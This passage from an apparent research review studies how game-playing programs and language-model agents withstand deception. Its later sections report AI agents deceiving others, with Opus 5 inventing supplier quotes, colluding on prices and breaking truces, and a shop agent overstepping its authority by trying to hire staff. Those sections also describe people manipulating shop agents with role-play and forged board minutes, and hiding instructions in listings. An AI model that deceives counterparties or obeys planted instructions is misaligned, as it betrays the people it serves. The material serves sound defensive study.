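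Training a policy only against its latest copy seems likely to leave gaps, because the policy can forget how to handle styles that the copy no longer uses. Straka and colleagues therefore deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which they expected to preserve some of that knowledge. Except early in training, the averaged network consistently beat the latest one, by a mean of 65 Elo points. This shows that averaging made the agent stronger against a similar network, but not that it helped against unfamiliar opponents.

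The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months in 2026 without further training. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. Including a few later games, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, 189 to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32 to 18.

These are the agent's results against humans during the two months.

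| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's losses | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 48 | 30.4% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 67 | 20.3% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 37 | 15.7% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 40 | 11.6% |

The agent lost more often to better players, as one would expect if its losses came from ordinary skill and luck. An exploit like the cyclic attack would let a weaker player win most of their games against it. None of the 24 opponents who played the agent at least ten times won more games than they lost.

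KyIe VaIentine had the best record among the 24 opponents, winning 9 of 21 games. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so one such result among 24 opponents is unremarkable. Mithraaaa and shimatetsu won only 3 of their 15 games after the two months ended. This small sample gives no sign that either had found a reliable trick.

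Mithraaaa's 67 wins in 256 games therefore do not show that the agent is exploitable. Winning 26 per cent of games gives an average of −0.48 per game, which does not raise the lower bound on exploitability, since exploitability is never below zero. The agent's 189 wins do not show that its exploitability is low either, because ladder players mostly use tactics that work against people, and even 256 games gave Mithraaaa little opportunity to find other tactics.

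The agent's success is good evidence that narrow self-play can generalise to the tactics that skilled humans normally use. Straka and colleagues relied on ladder results and did not report training an opponent specifically to beat the agent. Such a test should need fairly little computing time, because their simulator can play more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. They also released replays of all the rated games, so other researchers could check whether the agent's losses have a tactic in common.

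## Deception: acting on what the system infers

Players of Generals.io see only the squares near their own territory, so they must infer where the enemy army is from the few troops they can see. An opponent can exploit this by choosing which troops to show. In any deception, the opponent controls a signal, and the system uses it to draw a wrong conclusion about a hidden fact, which benefits the opponent. The signal may be a bet in poker, a column of lorries on a road or a seller's message to a shopping agent.

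A false signal helps the opponent only if the wrong inference it causes changes what the system does. *WiP* (2024), a paper on computer security, quotes the US military's definition of deception as misleading enemy decision makers into "specific actions (or inactions)" that help the deceiver's mission.

Bayes' rule shows where the opponent gets its influence. If h is a possible hidden fact and s is the signal,

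P(h | s) = P(s | h) × P(h) / P(s).

P(h) is how likely the fact was before the signal, P(s | h) is how often an opponent sends the signal when the fact is true, and P(s) is how often an opponent sends it overall. A trained system learns P(s | h) from the opponents it met in training, but its current opponent can send signals at quite different rates.

On a narrower definition, a tactic is deceptive only if it would fail once the system were shown the hidden fact, as a poker bluff fails once the cards are face up. The attacks on KataGo and the simulated robots succeeded with nothing hidden, so by this test they worked by surprise. The Marines under the cardboard box deceived the Squad X detector, while those who somersaulted only surprised it.

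### Hiding the real and showing the false

The military strategists Bell and Whaley defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality", according to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021). They held that there are only two ways to deceive: hiding the real and showing the false. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (2018) lists their three variations on each. In the table, the examples of hiding come from *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of AI agents in a social game where some players secretly kill others.

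| Way | Variation | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the real | Masking | Removes any trace of it | Checks for witnesses before a killing |
| Hiding the real | Repackaging | Makes it look harmless | Pretends to do routine work while planning to kill |
| Hiding the real | Dazzling | Confuses or overloads the observer | Calls an emergency meeting at a disruptive moment |
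| Showing the false | Mimicking | Copies something real | Bets a weak poker hand exactly like a strong one |
| Showing the false | Inventing | Creates something that does not exist | Announces a fictitious army unit |
| Showing the false | Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Feints on the left before attacking on the right |

The categories overlap in practice. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) classifies decoys as hiding the real, because the network defenders it covers mostly used fake targets to conceal genuine ones. It classifies honeypots, which are fake computer systems built to attract intruders, as showing the false.

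According to Pawlick and colleagues, hiding leaves the target with noisy or uncertain information, while showing the false creates a specific wrong belief. A system that can detect its own uncertainty can act cautiously or look again, but it won't be prompted to do either if it is confident in a false belief. Showing the false is therefore likely to be more dangerous to a program that acts on its best guess.

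### Deception without intentions

Many philosophers would say that only something with intentions can deceive. Pawlick and colleagues adopt Mahon's definition, in which the deceiver intentionally causes another person to hold a false belief or lack a true one. It is doubtful that a trained network has intentions, or that a trained system it misleads has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Researchers have proposed definitions based on what the system does, not what it intends. According to *AI Deception* (2023), an AI system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematically" excludes accidents. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), classifies a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the sender.

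Another approach keeps the word "intention" but defines it by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a test by Ward and colleagues. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative policy equally good for the agent. Suppose a poker network bluffs with a large bet because opponents usually call small ones. If opponents were certain to believe the hand was strong, a small bet would win the pot just as often. By this test, the network made the large bet to create that belief.

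A network can meet this test without being trained to deceive. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader that learned by reinforcement to maximise profit and discovered spoofing, the practice of placing orders that are not meant to be filled to move the price. It needed only the ability to place and cancel orders. The paper also covers research in which a model learned both to spoof and to disguise its orders as ordinary market-making, which is a clear case of repackaging.

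The adversary's intent makes little difference to the victim's robustness, because the false inference does the same harm either way. Intent does matter when regulators have to decide who is responsible, since the usual definition of spoofing refers to the trader's intent.

### A bluff in numbers

Suppose there is 1 in the pot and the opponent bets 1. The system can fold and lose the pot, or pay 1 to call and see the opponent's cards. If the bet is a bluff, the caller wins 2, made up of the pot and the opponent's bet. If the hand is strong, the caller loses 1. When a fraction b of bets are bluffs, calling is worth

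2 × b − 1 × (1 − b) = 3b − 1,

which is positive only if more than a third of bets are bluffs.

Suppose a system is trained against opponents who are bluffing in a fifth of their bets. Calling these bets loses 0.4 on average, so the system learns to fold every time. Always folding is the best response to those opponents, but a new opponent can bet with every weak hand and take the pot each time.

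Calling half the time removes the incentive to bluff. If the system calls with probability c, a bluff wins 1 when the system folds and loses 1 when it calls, so the bluff's expected value is (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c, which is zero at c = ½.

To compare complete strategies, suppose the opponent has a strong hand half the time and always bets it. If it also bets a quarter of its weak hands, a fifth of its bets are bluffs, as with the opponents in training. The table shows the opponent's average winnings per hand.

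| The system's strategy | Opponent never bluffs | Opponent bluffs with ¼ of weak hands | Opponent always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Calls half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always calls | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.50 |

Calling half the time is the equilibrium strategy. Against the training opponents, it does 0.125 worse per hand than always folding, so training on those opponents alone would not produce it. But an opponent can't take more than 0.75 from a system that plays it, however often the opponent bluffs.

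With a pot of P and a bet of B, the same reasoning gives an equilibrium in which a fraction B / (P + 2B) of bets are bluffs and the other player calls with probability P / (P + B). *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one betting round. In every equilibrium where the first player sometimes opens with a bet, that player bets with a king three times as often as with a jack, the worst card. A quarter of these bets are therefore bluffs, which matches the formula for a pot of 2 and a bet of 1.

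The example also shows why deception is hard to detect from the inputs alone. The system has processed thousands of bets of this size, and each new one looks normal. Only the relation between the bets and the hidden cards has changed, and a player who always folds never sees those cards.

### Ataraxos and an opponent who could look for weaknesses

In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players have far more to hide than in poker, since there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em. A piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle, so a player can advance a weak piece as if it were strong, or leave a strong one still so that it looks like a bomb, which cannot move.

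The strongest evidence that a learned program can resist expert deception comes from Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. The games ran over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare, and he earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to the Ataraxos project page, which has recordings of all 20 games, another former world champion considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

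Niemeijer also played Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side in which good play involves more bluffing. He won 21 games, lost 26 and drew 3 against a version of Ataraxos that did not search ahead. He then played 50 games against the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way but searched ahead, and won 14, lost 31 and drew 5. His practice evidently did not give him a reliable exploit, although the search had also made the program stronger.

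DeepMind's DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, shows why it matters that Niemeijer knew he was facing a program. In 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a public website against people who, like most of AlphaStar's opponents on the public ladder, did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the top-ranked players who tried it. The championship opponents knew they were facing a program, but they were also much better players than the online opponents, so skill probably explains part of the difference.

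**Regularised self-play** is how Ataraxos learned to play. To damp the cycles that self-play tends to fall into, Sokota and colleagues penalised the program for becoming too predictable and for changing too quickly. In simplified form, each update looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − β × KL(π, π_old).

Here π(a) is the probability of move a, and q(a) is its estimated value. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The policy ρ picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it, and π_old is the policy before the update. The researchers began with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduced both.

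Reducing the pull too quickly produced fast early gains but "collapsed the entropy of the model", meaning that its choices lost most of their randomness. Sokota and colleagues say this often made the program easy to exploit. They report this as an observation from training, not a measured result, but it fits the bluffing example, where a player who always makes the same choice is the easiest to beat. Lost randomness probably also harms learning in self-play, because a program that stops bluffing in some situation also stops learning how to respond to bluffs there.

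A belief network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on games the finished policy played against itself, where the true identities were known. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the network to generate plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It tries its candidate moves in each arrangement, plays the games forward for up to 40 moves and averages the estimated results. It then makes one more update of the kind shown above, for this decision only, and picks its move at random according to the resulting probabilities.

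The belief network is an obvious target for deception because it assumes that opponents move their pieces much as Ataraxos would. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training to make it more reliable against people. They also measured how much the program depends on its beliefs. Its Elo rating was 2,218 with the belief network and 2,148 with beliefs suited to an opponent who moves at random, which ignore most of what a piece's movements reveal. Without any search, its rating was 2,095.

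Losing most of this information therefore lowered the rating by only 70 points. An opponent who planted specific false beliefs could do more harm, but the penalty for moving away from the trained policy also limits how far a mistaken estimate can change the program's play. Without this penalty, the rating fell to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then relied on quirks of its own network that did not hold for other opponents.

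The match with Niemeijer does not show that Ataraxos has low exploitability. Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to find a weakness, far fewer than a trained adversary gets. Attendees at the 2025 world championship played another 40 games and won 2, but nobody in either event had trained a program specifically to beat Ataraxos.

### Baiting a system that adapts

An opponent cannot mislead Ataraxos by feigning weakness from one game to the next, because nothing that happens in one game changes how it plays another. For the same reason, it cannot learn to exploit a weak opponent's habits. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker program, AlphaExploitem, to do this using the record of earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the simple opponents it had faced in training, but only 0.54 when the researchers withheld the record.

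If a system learns from its opponent's behaviour, the opponent can choose that behaviour to mislead it. In the bluffing example, an opponent might bluff with every weak hand until the system starts calling every bet. The opponent loses nothing by doing this while the system still calls half the time, because it wins 0.75 per hand however often it bluffs. Once the system always calls, the opponent stops bluffing and wins 1.00 per hand. This deception works even though the system has correctly described the opponent's past play, because that play doesn't reveal what the opponent will do next.

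Murgoci and colleagues assume that flawed opponents do not adapt to AlphaExploitem. One of their test opponents alternates between betting wildly and always folding, but it switches every 50 hands regardless of how the program plays. Their results therefore show that adaptation can be profitable, but not whether it is safe.

A restricted response limits the danger by preparing for the possibility that the opponent's habits are not real. Li and Huang built a poker program that tracks how often its opponent takes each kind of action. It treats a habit as real only when the statistical evidence puts it clearly outside equilibrium play. The program then solves a modified game in which the opponent's probabilities at each decision are

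p × (the observed habit) + (1 − p) × (free play against the program).

When p = 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and when p = 1, it is a best response to the observed habit but may itself be very easy to exploit. The program tries several values in between. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the strategy's exact exploitability and rejects it if that exceeds a limit, set at 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em.

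Li and Huang tested the program against an opponent that displayed a strong bias, waited for the program to adapt and then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over 800 hands, compared with 1.25 without the budget. This protection works even if the program does not detect the deception, because the program never uses a strategy that could lose more than the budget on average, however badly it misjudges its opponent.

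This safety sharply limits how much the program wins. Against 24 opponents with fixed flaws, it won 0.209 chips per hand, while a player who knew those flaws perfectly would have won 1.169. Much of the shortfall arises because the program waits for evidence before adapting. Against 12 opponents whose small errors were spread across many decisions, it found enough evidence to adapt to one within 800 hands and to seven within 5,000. A simpler method played a full best response to the estimated habits half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. It won slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but one of its strategies had an exploitability of 2.04, almost 14 times the budget.

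Li and Huang's guarantee depends on calculating exploitability exactly, which is possible only in small games. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) tried a looser version of the idea with simulated robots. Two agents controlled different parts of one body, with one rewarded for moving it forwards and the other for moving it backwards. The forward agent adapted to an unfamiliar opponent after ten recorded games while another opponent trained to exploit it as it changed.

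The researchers trained the forward agent against a model of the unfamiliar opponent. They trained that model to imitate the recorded play and to stay close to a group of five varied opponents from earlier training. The table compares results with and without this second requirement. An adaptation score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained directly against the unfamiliar opponent. A robustness score of 1 means it resisted the exploiter as well as an agent trained only against the varied group. Each of these two reference agents scores 0 on the other measure.

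| Robot | Model of the opponent | Adaptation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Kept close to the group | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Swimmer | Not kept close | 0.67 | −0.92 |
| Ant | Kept close to the group | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Ant | Not kept close | 0.76 | −0.60 |

Staying close to the group reduced adaptation somewhat but prevented most of the exploitation. The scores may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Shen and How chose its settings using results against the same two opponents. The unfamiliar opponent also never pretended to be weak, so the experiment shows that adapting makes a system easier to exploit, but not how well the method would withstand deliberate baiting.

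### Decoys and feints on the battlefield

Armies have long used dummy tanks and false movements, and these should also work on automated target recognition, software that finds and labels military targets in sensor images. Suppose an army has 10 real tanks and 30 decoys that the software cannot tell apart. If the software labels all 40 as tanks and the attacker picks targets at random, three out of four missiles will hit decoys on average. Making the software more sensitive would not help, because it already finds every tank. It would need other evidence that the decoys do not reproduce, such as engine heat.

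Few public experiments test decoys against such software. The nearest evidence concerns feints, attacks meant to draw attention away from the real one. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports on RAID, a program that predicts enemy moves. In experiments, the people playing the enemy attempted nine feints. RAID identified four, and a human staff identified three.

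The sample is small, and the difference could easily be chance. The number of feints caught is also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, since a program that labelled every attack a feint would catch all nine. These experiments had no hidden forces, and RAID combined machine learning with game theory and experts' rules. The result suggests that feints are hard for both people and software, but it is little evidence of how a learned target recogniser would cope with decoys.

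### False orders in financial markets

Evidence from simulated markets is more detailed. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell an asset at each price, and many trading programs use it to predict the price. A large volume of sell orders suggests that the price will fall. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) describes how a spoofer exploits this. To buy cheaply, the spoofer places a large sell order without meaning to sell, waits for the price to drop, cancels the order and buys. Spoofing is illegal, but the spoofer uses the same kinds of order as other traders and does not tamper with anyone's software or data.

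A spoofer can also create a stronger impression by spreading false orders over several prices, which is called layering. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that spoofers place their orders deep in the book, away from the current price. This makes sense because a closer order might execute before the spoofer can cancel it.

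*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tests which traders spoofing harms. Its simulated market has 500 traders who make random offers, 500 who compare the price with their own valuation of the asset, and 10 fast traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. The spoofer, which placed false orders, made a profit and harmed the traders who read the book. The harm increased with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. The experiment compared the spoofer with an "honest" version that left out the false orders. These results are good evidence that the damage came through what the victims inferred, although the victims were simple simulated traders, not large trained networks.

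Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, directly attacked the trained networks in three trading programs, including one from an industrial partner. They trained an adversary to trade in the same simulated market, rewarding it both for changing the target program's decisions and for protecting its own money. They ran each trading day with and without the adversary. Across three market set-ups, the adversary cut the programs' returns by 64 to 95 per cent.

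Only 10 to 18 per cent of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the adversary, so most of the harm came from its effect on the market. The adversary lost between 14 and 43 per cent of its budget, and the industrial program was the most expensive to attack. The adversary saw the victim's decisions and the probabilities behind them, which an ordinary trader on an exchange would not.

It is less clear that the adversary deceived its victims. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the adversary mostly changed the order book so that it no longer resembled the victims' training data. If so, the attack worked at least partly by surprise. Some of the losses may also have come simply from another large trader moving the price. Researchers could test how much of the damage depended on the adversary's choice of orders by comparing it with a trader that places orders of the same size at random.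 To separate deception from surprise, they could also tell the victims which orders were the adversary's and see whether the victims still lost money.

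## Language-model agents facing deceptive people and agents

Anyone dealing with a language-model agent can write to it in ordinary sentences, whereas a spoofer can reach a trading program only through orders, which are limited to what the exchange allows. The agent's model receives its instructions, the record of its work so far and other people's messages as text, and responds with more text. Some of this output is conversation, and some is commands to other software, such as to change a price or pay a supplier. An opponent's words are therefore part of the input the agent uses to choose its actions.

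These agents also face a much wider range of tactics than a game player does. A Go player has at most 362 options on any turn (the 361 points of the board and a pass). A 60-word message drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words can take 1,000⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, forms, more than the number of positions in Go, and messages can be longer. Most of these messages would be gibberish, but a sender can use the meaningful ones to claim that the rules have changed, that the sender is in charge or that the agent has misunderstood its job. No Go move can do this, because the rules of the game fix what each move does.

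The zero-sum definition of exploitability does not apply directly to language-model agents. A shop and its customer can both gain from a sale, and nobody can calculate a best response over every possible conversation. Researchers instead measure how much money an agent loses, or how its choices change when the other side starts lying.

### A shop whose customers could talk it into losses

In early 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model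 can process at once.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. They talked it into issuing many discount codes, which others then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. However, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

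The shop's losses are a poor measure of how easily people could manipulate the agent, because an agent this careless would lose money even if every customer were honest. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost, because it had quoted prices without doing any research. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

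Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions.

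The shop rarely had loss-making weeks any more. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the compulsory research helped most and that the chief executive may have hindered the shop, because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

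It is hard to say how much more robust the shop became. The model, tools and instructions all changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have reduced the number granted anyway. Some of them tried other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name, and the agent accepted this without evidence. It later announced that another employee was the actual chief executive of the business, and the project's supervisors had to intervene.

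### Forged board papers in a newsroom

Anthropic then let outsiders try both versions. The Wall Street Journal ran the shop in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025, and its columnist Joanna Stern stocked the machine. The first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while a handful of people were using the chat, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined.

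Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then told the agent it was breaking a company rule he had invented and demanded that it stop charging. The agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

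A week later, the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. At first, the shopkeeper rejected requests for price cuts and special orders. Long then gave it a forged document stating that the company's mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. He also gave it forged minutes saying the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed the claims on to the chief executive, which eventually accepted them, and everything became free again.

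The chief executive agent was a weak check on this attack because it ran on the same kind of model and received the news of the board's decision from the agent that had already accepted the forgery. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up, which makes a model more likely to lose track of its original goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models available to ordinary users.

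The newsroom trial is good evidence that a determined person could defeat this set-up, including the improved version. It does not provide a failure rate, because nobody counted the unsuccessful attempts. A commercial product with more safeguards might have taken longer to defeat.

### False claims in a simulated market

For a controlled comparison, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which agents shop for customers and other agents sell for restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's result is

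U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, V is twice the average price of the items wanted, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer whose items cost $20 on average gains $22 from the right meal at $18. A meal at the same price that misses one requirement costs the customer the full $18.

Bansal and colleagues compared honest business descriptions with manipulative ones. Three of the manipulations were false claims of a kind people also encounter: fake awards and certificates, invented reviews, and scares about competitors. Two others were instructions to the shopping agent hidden in the description. The researchers measured how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

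| Shopping agent's model | Effect of false claims | Effect of hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none | Virtually none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Some, from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B (small open models) | Clearly more payments | Often captured every payment |

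Newer and larger models mostly did better in this market. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation there, but it accepted Long's forged minutes in the newsroom. The market's manipulations were fixed text in a business description, and the agent had one short task. In the newsroom, Long could watch how the agent reacted, try something else and invent documents that fitted its situation, while the agent's context window filled with weeks of other people's messages. Resisting a fixed set of manipulations is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a person who keeps trying.

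A seller could also exploit the shopping agents without lying, by replying first. Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims but still took the first offer every time in some conditions. The cost to the customer depends on how much better the later offers would have been.

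Showing agents more businesses also led to worse purchases. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them. A dishonest seller could try to cause this by filling the market with poor listings, a form of dazzling, but the researchers did not test it.

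### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language model usually reads its user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of one sequence of text. Training teaches it to obey the request and treat the page as information, but this can fail. An opponent can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instruction-like text in something the agent will read, such as a product listing, an email or a shared document.

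An agent that obeys a prompt injection hidden by a seller has started to serve the seller, whereas an agent that believes an ordinary lie, such as a restaurant's fake award, is still trying to serve its customer. Correcting the first agent's beliefs about the restaurant would not necessarily help, because it may no longer be choosing on the restaurant's merits.

Hiding an instruction in one's own listing is a tactic within the shared environment, because it uses only the access that every seller has. Breaking into the platform to edit a competitor's listing would be tampering. A platform can defend against tampering by securing its database, but it still has to let sellers describe what they sell.

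The success of hidden instructions varied widely between models in October 2025. In the restaurant market, the manipulative business using the stronger of the two hidden instructions received an average of 1.6 out of three payments from Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. It often received all three from GPT-4o and the small open models, and almost none of its manipulations worked on Sonnet 4.5.

These figures are lower bounds on what an opponent could achieve, because the attacks used only two fixed instructions and a real seller could rewrite a listing until it worked. The models tested are also at least a generation older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which played each other in the StarCraft tournament of October 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed against the newest agents.

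### Why the agents gave in

An agent can suffer the same loss because it believes something false, because it agrees too readily, or because the shop is badly designed, and each cause needs a different remedy. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the correct information and see whether it acts differently.

This happened by chance several times in Anthropic's office. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. A colleague then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the chief executive agent cancelled the plan. The shopkeeper agent also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. Both agents acted sensibly once they were given the fact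 they lacked, without having to be made less obliging.

The agent's mistake with discounts was different, because it had the relevant information and nobody had deceived it. When an employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was on the staff, the agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days, it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Poor memory may also have contributed, because the agent had to rely on notes to keep track of its decisions from one week to the next.

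The forged board papers are harder to classify. The agent mistakenly treated a document supplied by a customer as proof of what the board had decided. Excessive compliance only partly explains this, because obeying the papers would have been correct if they had been genuine. A human manager might have made the same mistake at first, but would probably have called a board member before giving away the stock.

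Controls outside the agent could have made this mistake harmless. A checkout that refused to sell below cost without the owner's approval would have protected the stock even if the agent had accepted the minutes as true. Anthropic applied this idea to purchases in its own office, where the agent could pay suppliers only through a person. However, a shop that needs approval for every unusual price loses much of the benefit of an autonomous shopkeeper.

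In the market experiment, all the shopping agents used the same search tool, messages and payment system, yet some models sent every payment to a manipulative seller and others sent almost none. The surrounding system therefore cannot explain all the failures, and better models evidently avoid many of them. For losses like those in the newsroom, where a patient opponent can keep inventing new evidence, a limit set outside the model seems more dependable than relying on the model to recognise every forgery.

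### Bargaining with other agents

An agent can also lose money to a better negotiator that tells no lies. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes, then made deals for a week without consulting them. In the version whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

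Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

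Employees did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic did not design the market to be adversarial, and the price gap probably reflects general bargaining skill rather than a particular weakness in Haiku. But if people cannot tell that their agent has bargained badly, they may also fail to notice when someone has cheated it.

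Other tests give agents a reason to deceive. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the business has to deal with adversarial suppliers, and each model's score is the average of five runs. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026, turning $500 into an average of about $11,182.

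Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived others less than its predecessors but made less money. A post on Backlist links the lower earnings to poor robustness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic's documentation lists among the model's failings. If that is right, a model can become more honest and easier to cheat at the same time. However, the score depends on pricing, planning and stock control as well as resistance to bad suppliers, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

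A competitive version of the simulation puts several agents in the same location, where they can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that each agent knew its competitors were AI systems but not which models they were. In a round on 24 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers to get better prices and joined schemes to coordinate prices with its competitors. Across all runs, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models, so a good record in a developer's own tests does not guarantee honest dealing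 in a competition.

These counts measure how often agents deceived, not how much their counterparts lost. Breaking a truce helps an agent only if a competitor still keeps it, which suggests that the other agents sometimes trusted Opus 5 when they should not have. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol broke far fewer truces and still finished ahead in the July round. Language-model agents can clearly deceive one another, both here and in the social game that *Lies We Can See* covers. Measuring their resistance to deception would require comparing the same agents against honest and dishonest opponents.

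### Steering how another agent learns

The shop and market agents did not update their models' weights while they worked, so a lie could affect them only through the text they read. If an agent keeps training on its own experience, an opponent can also choose its behaviour to influence what the agent learns, which is called opponent shaping. This resembles baiting a poker program into a bad strategy, but it continues through many rounds of training.

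*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's reward.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
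|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

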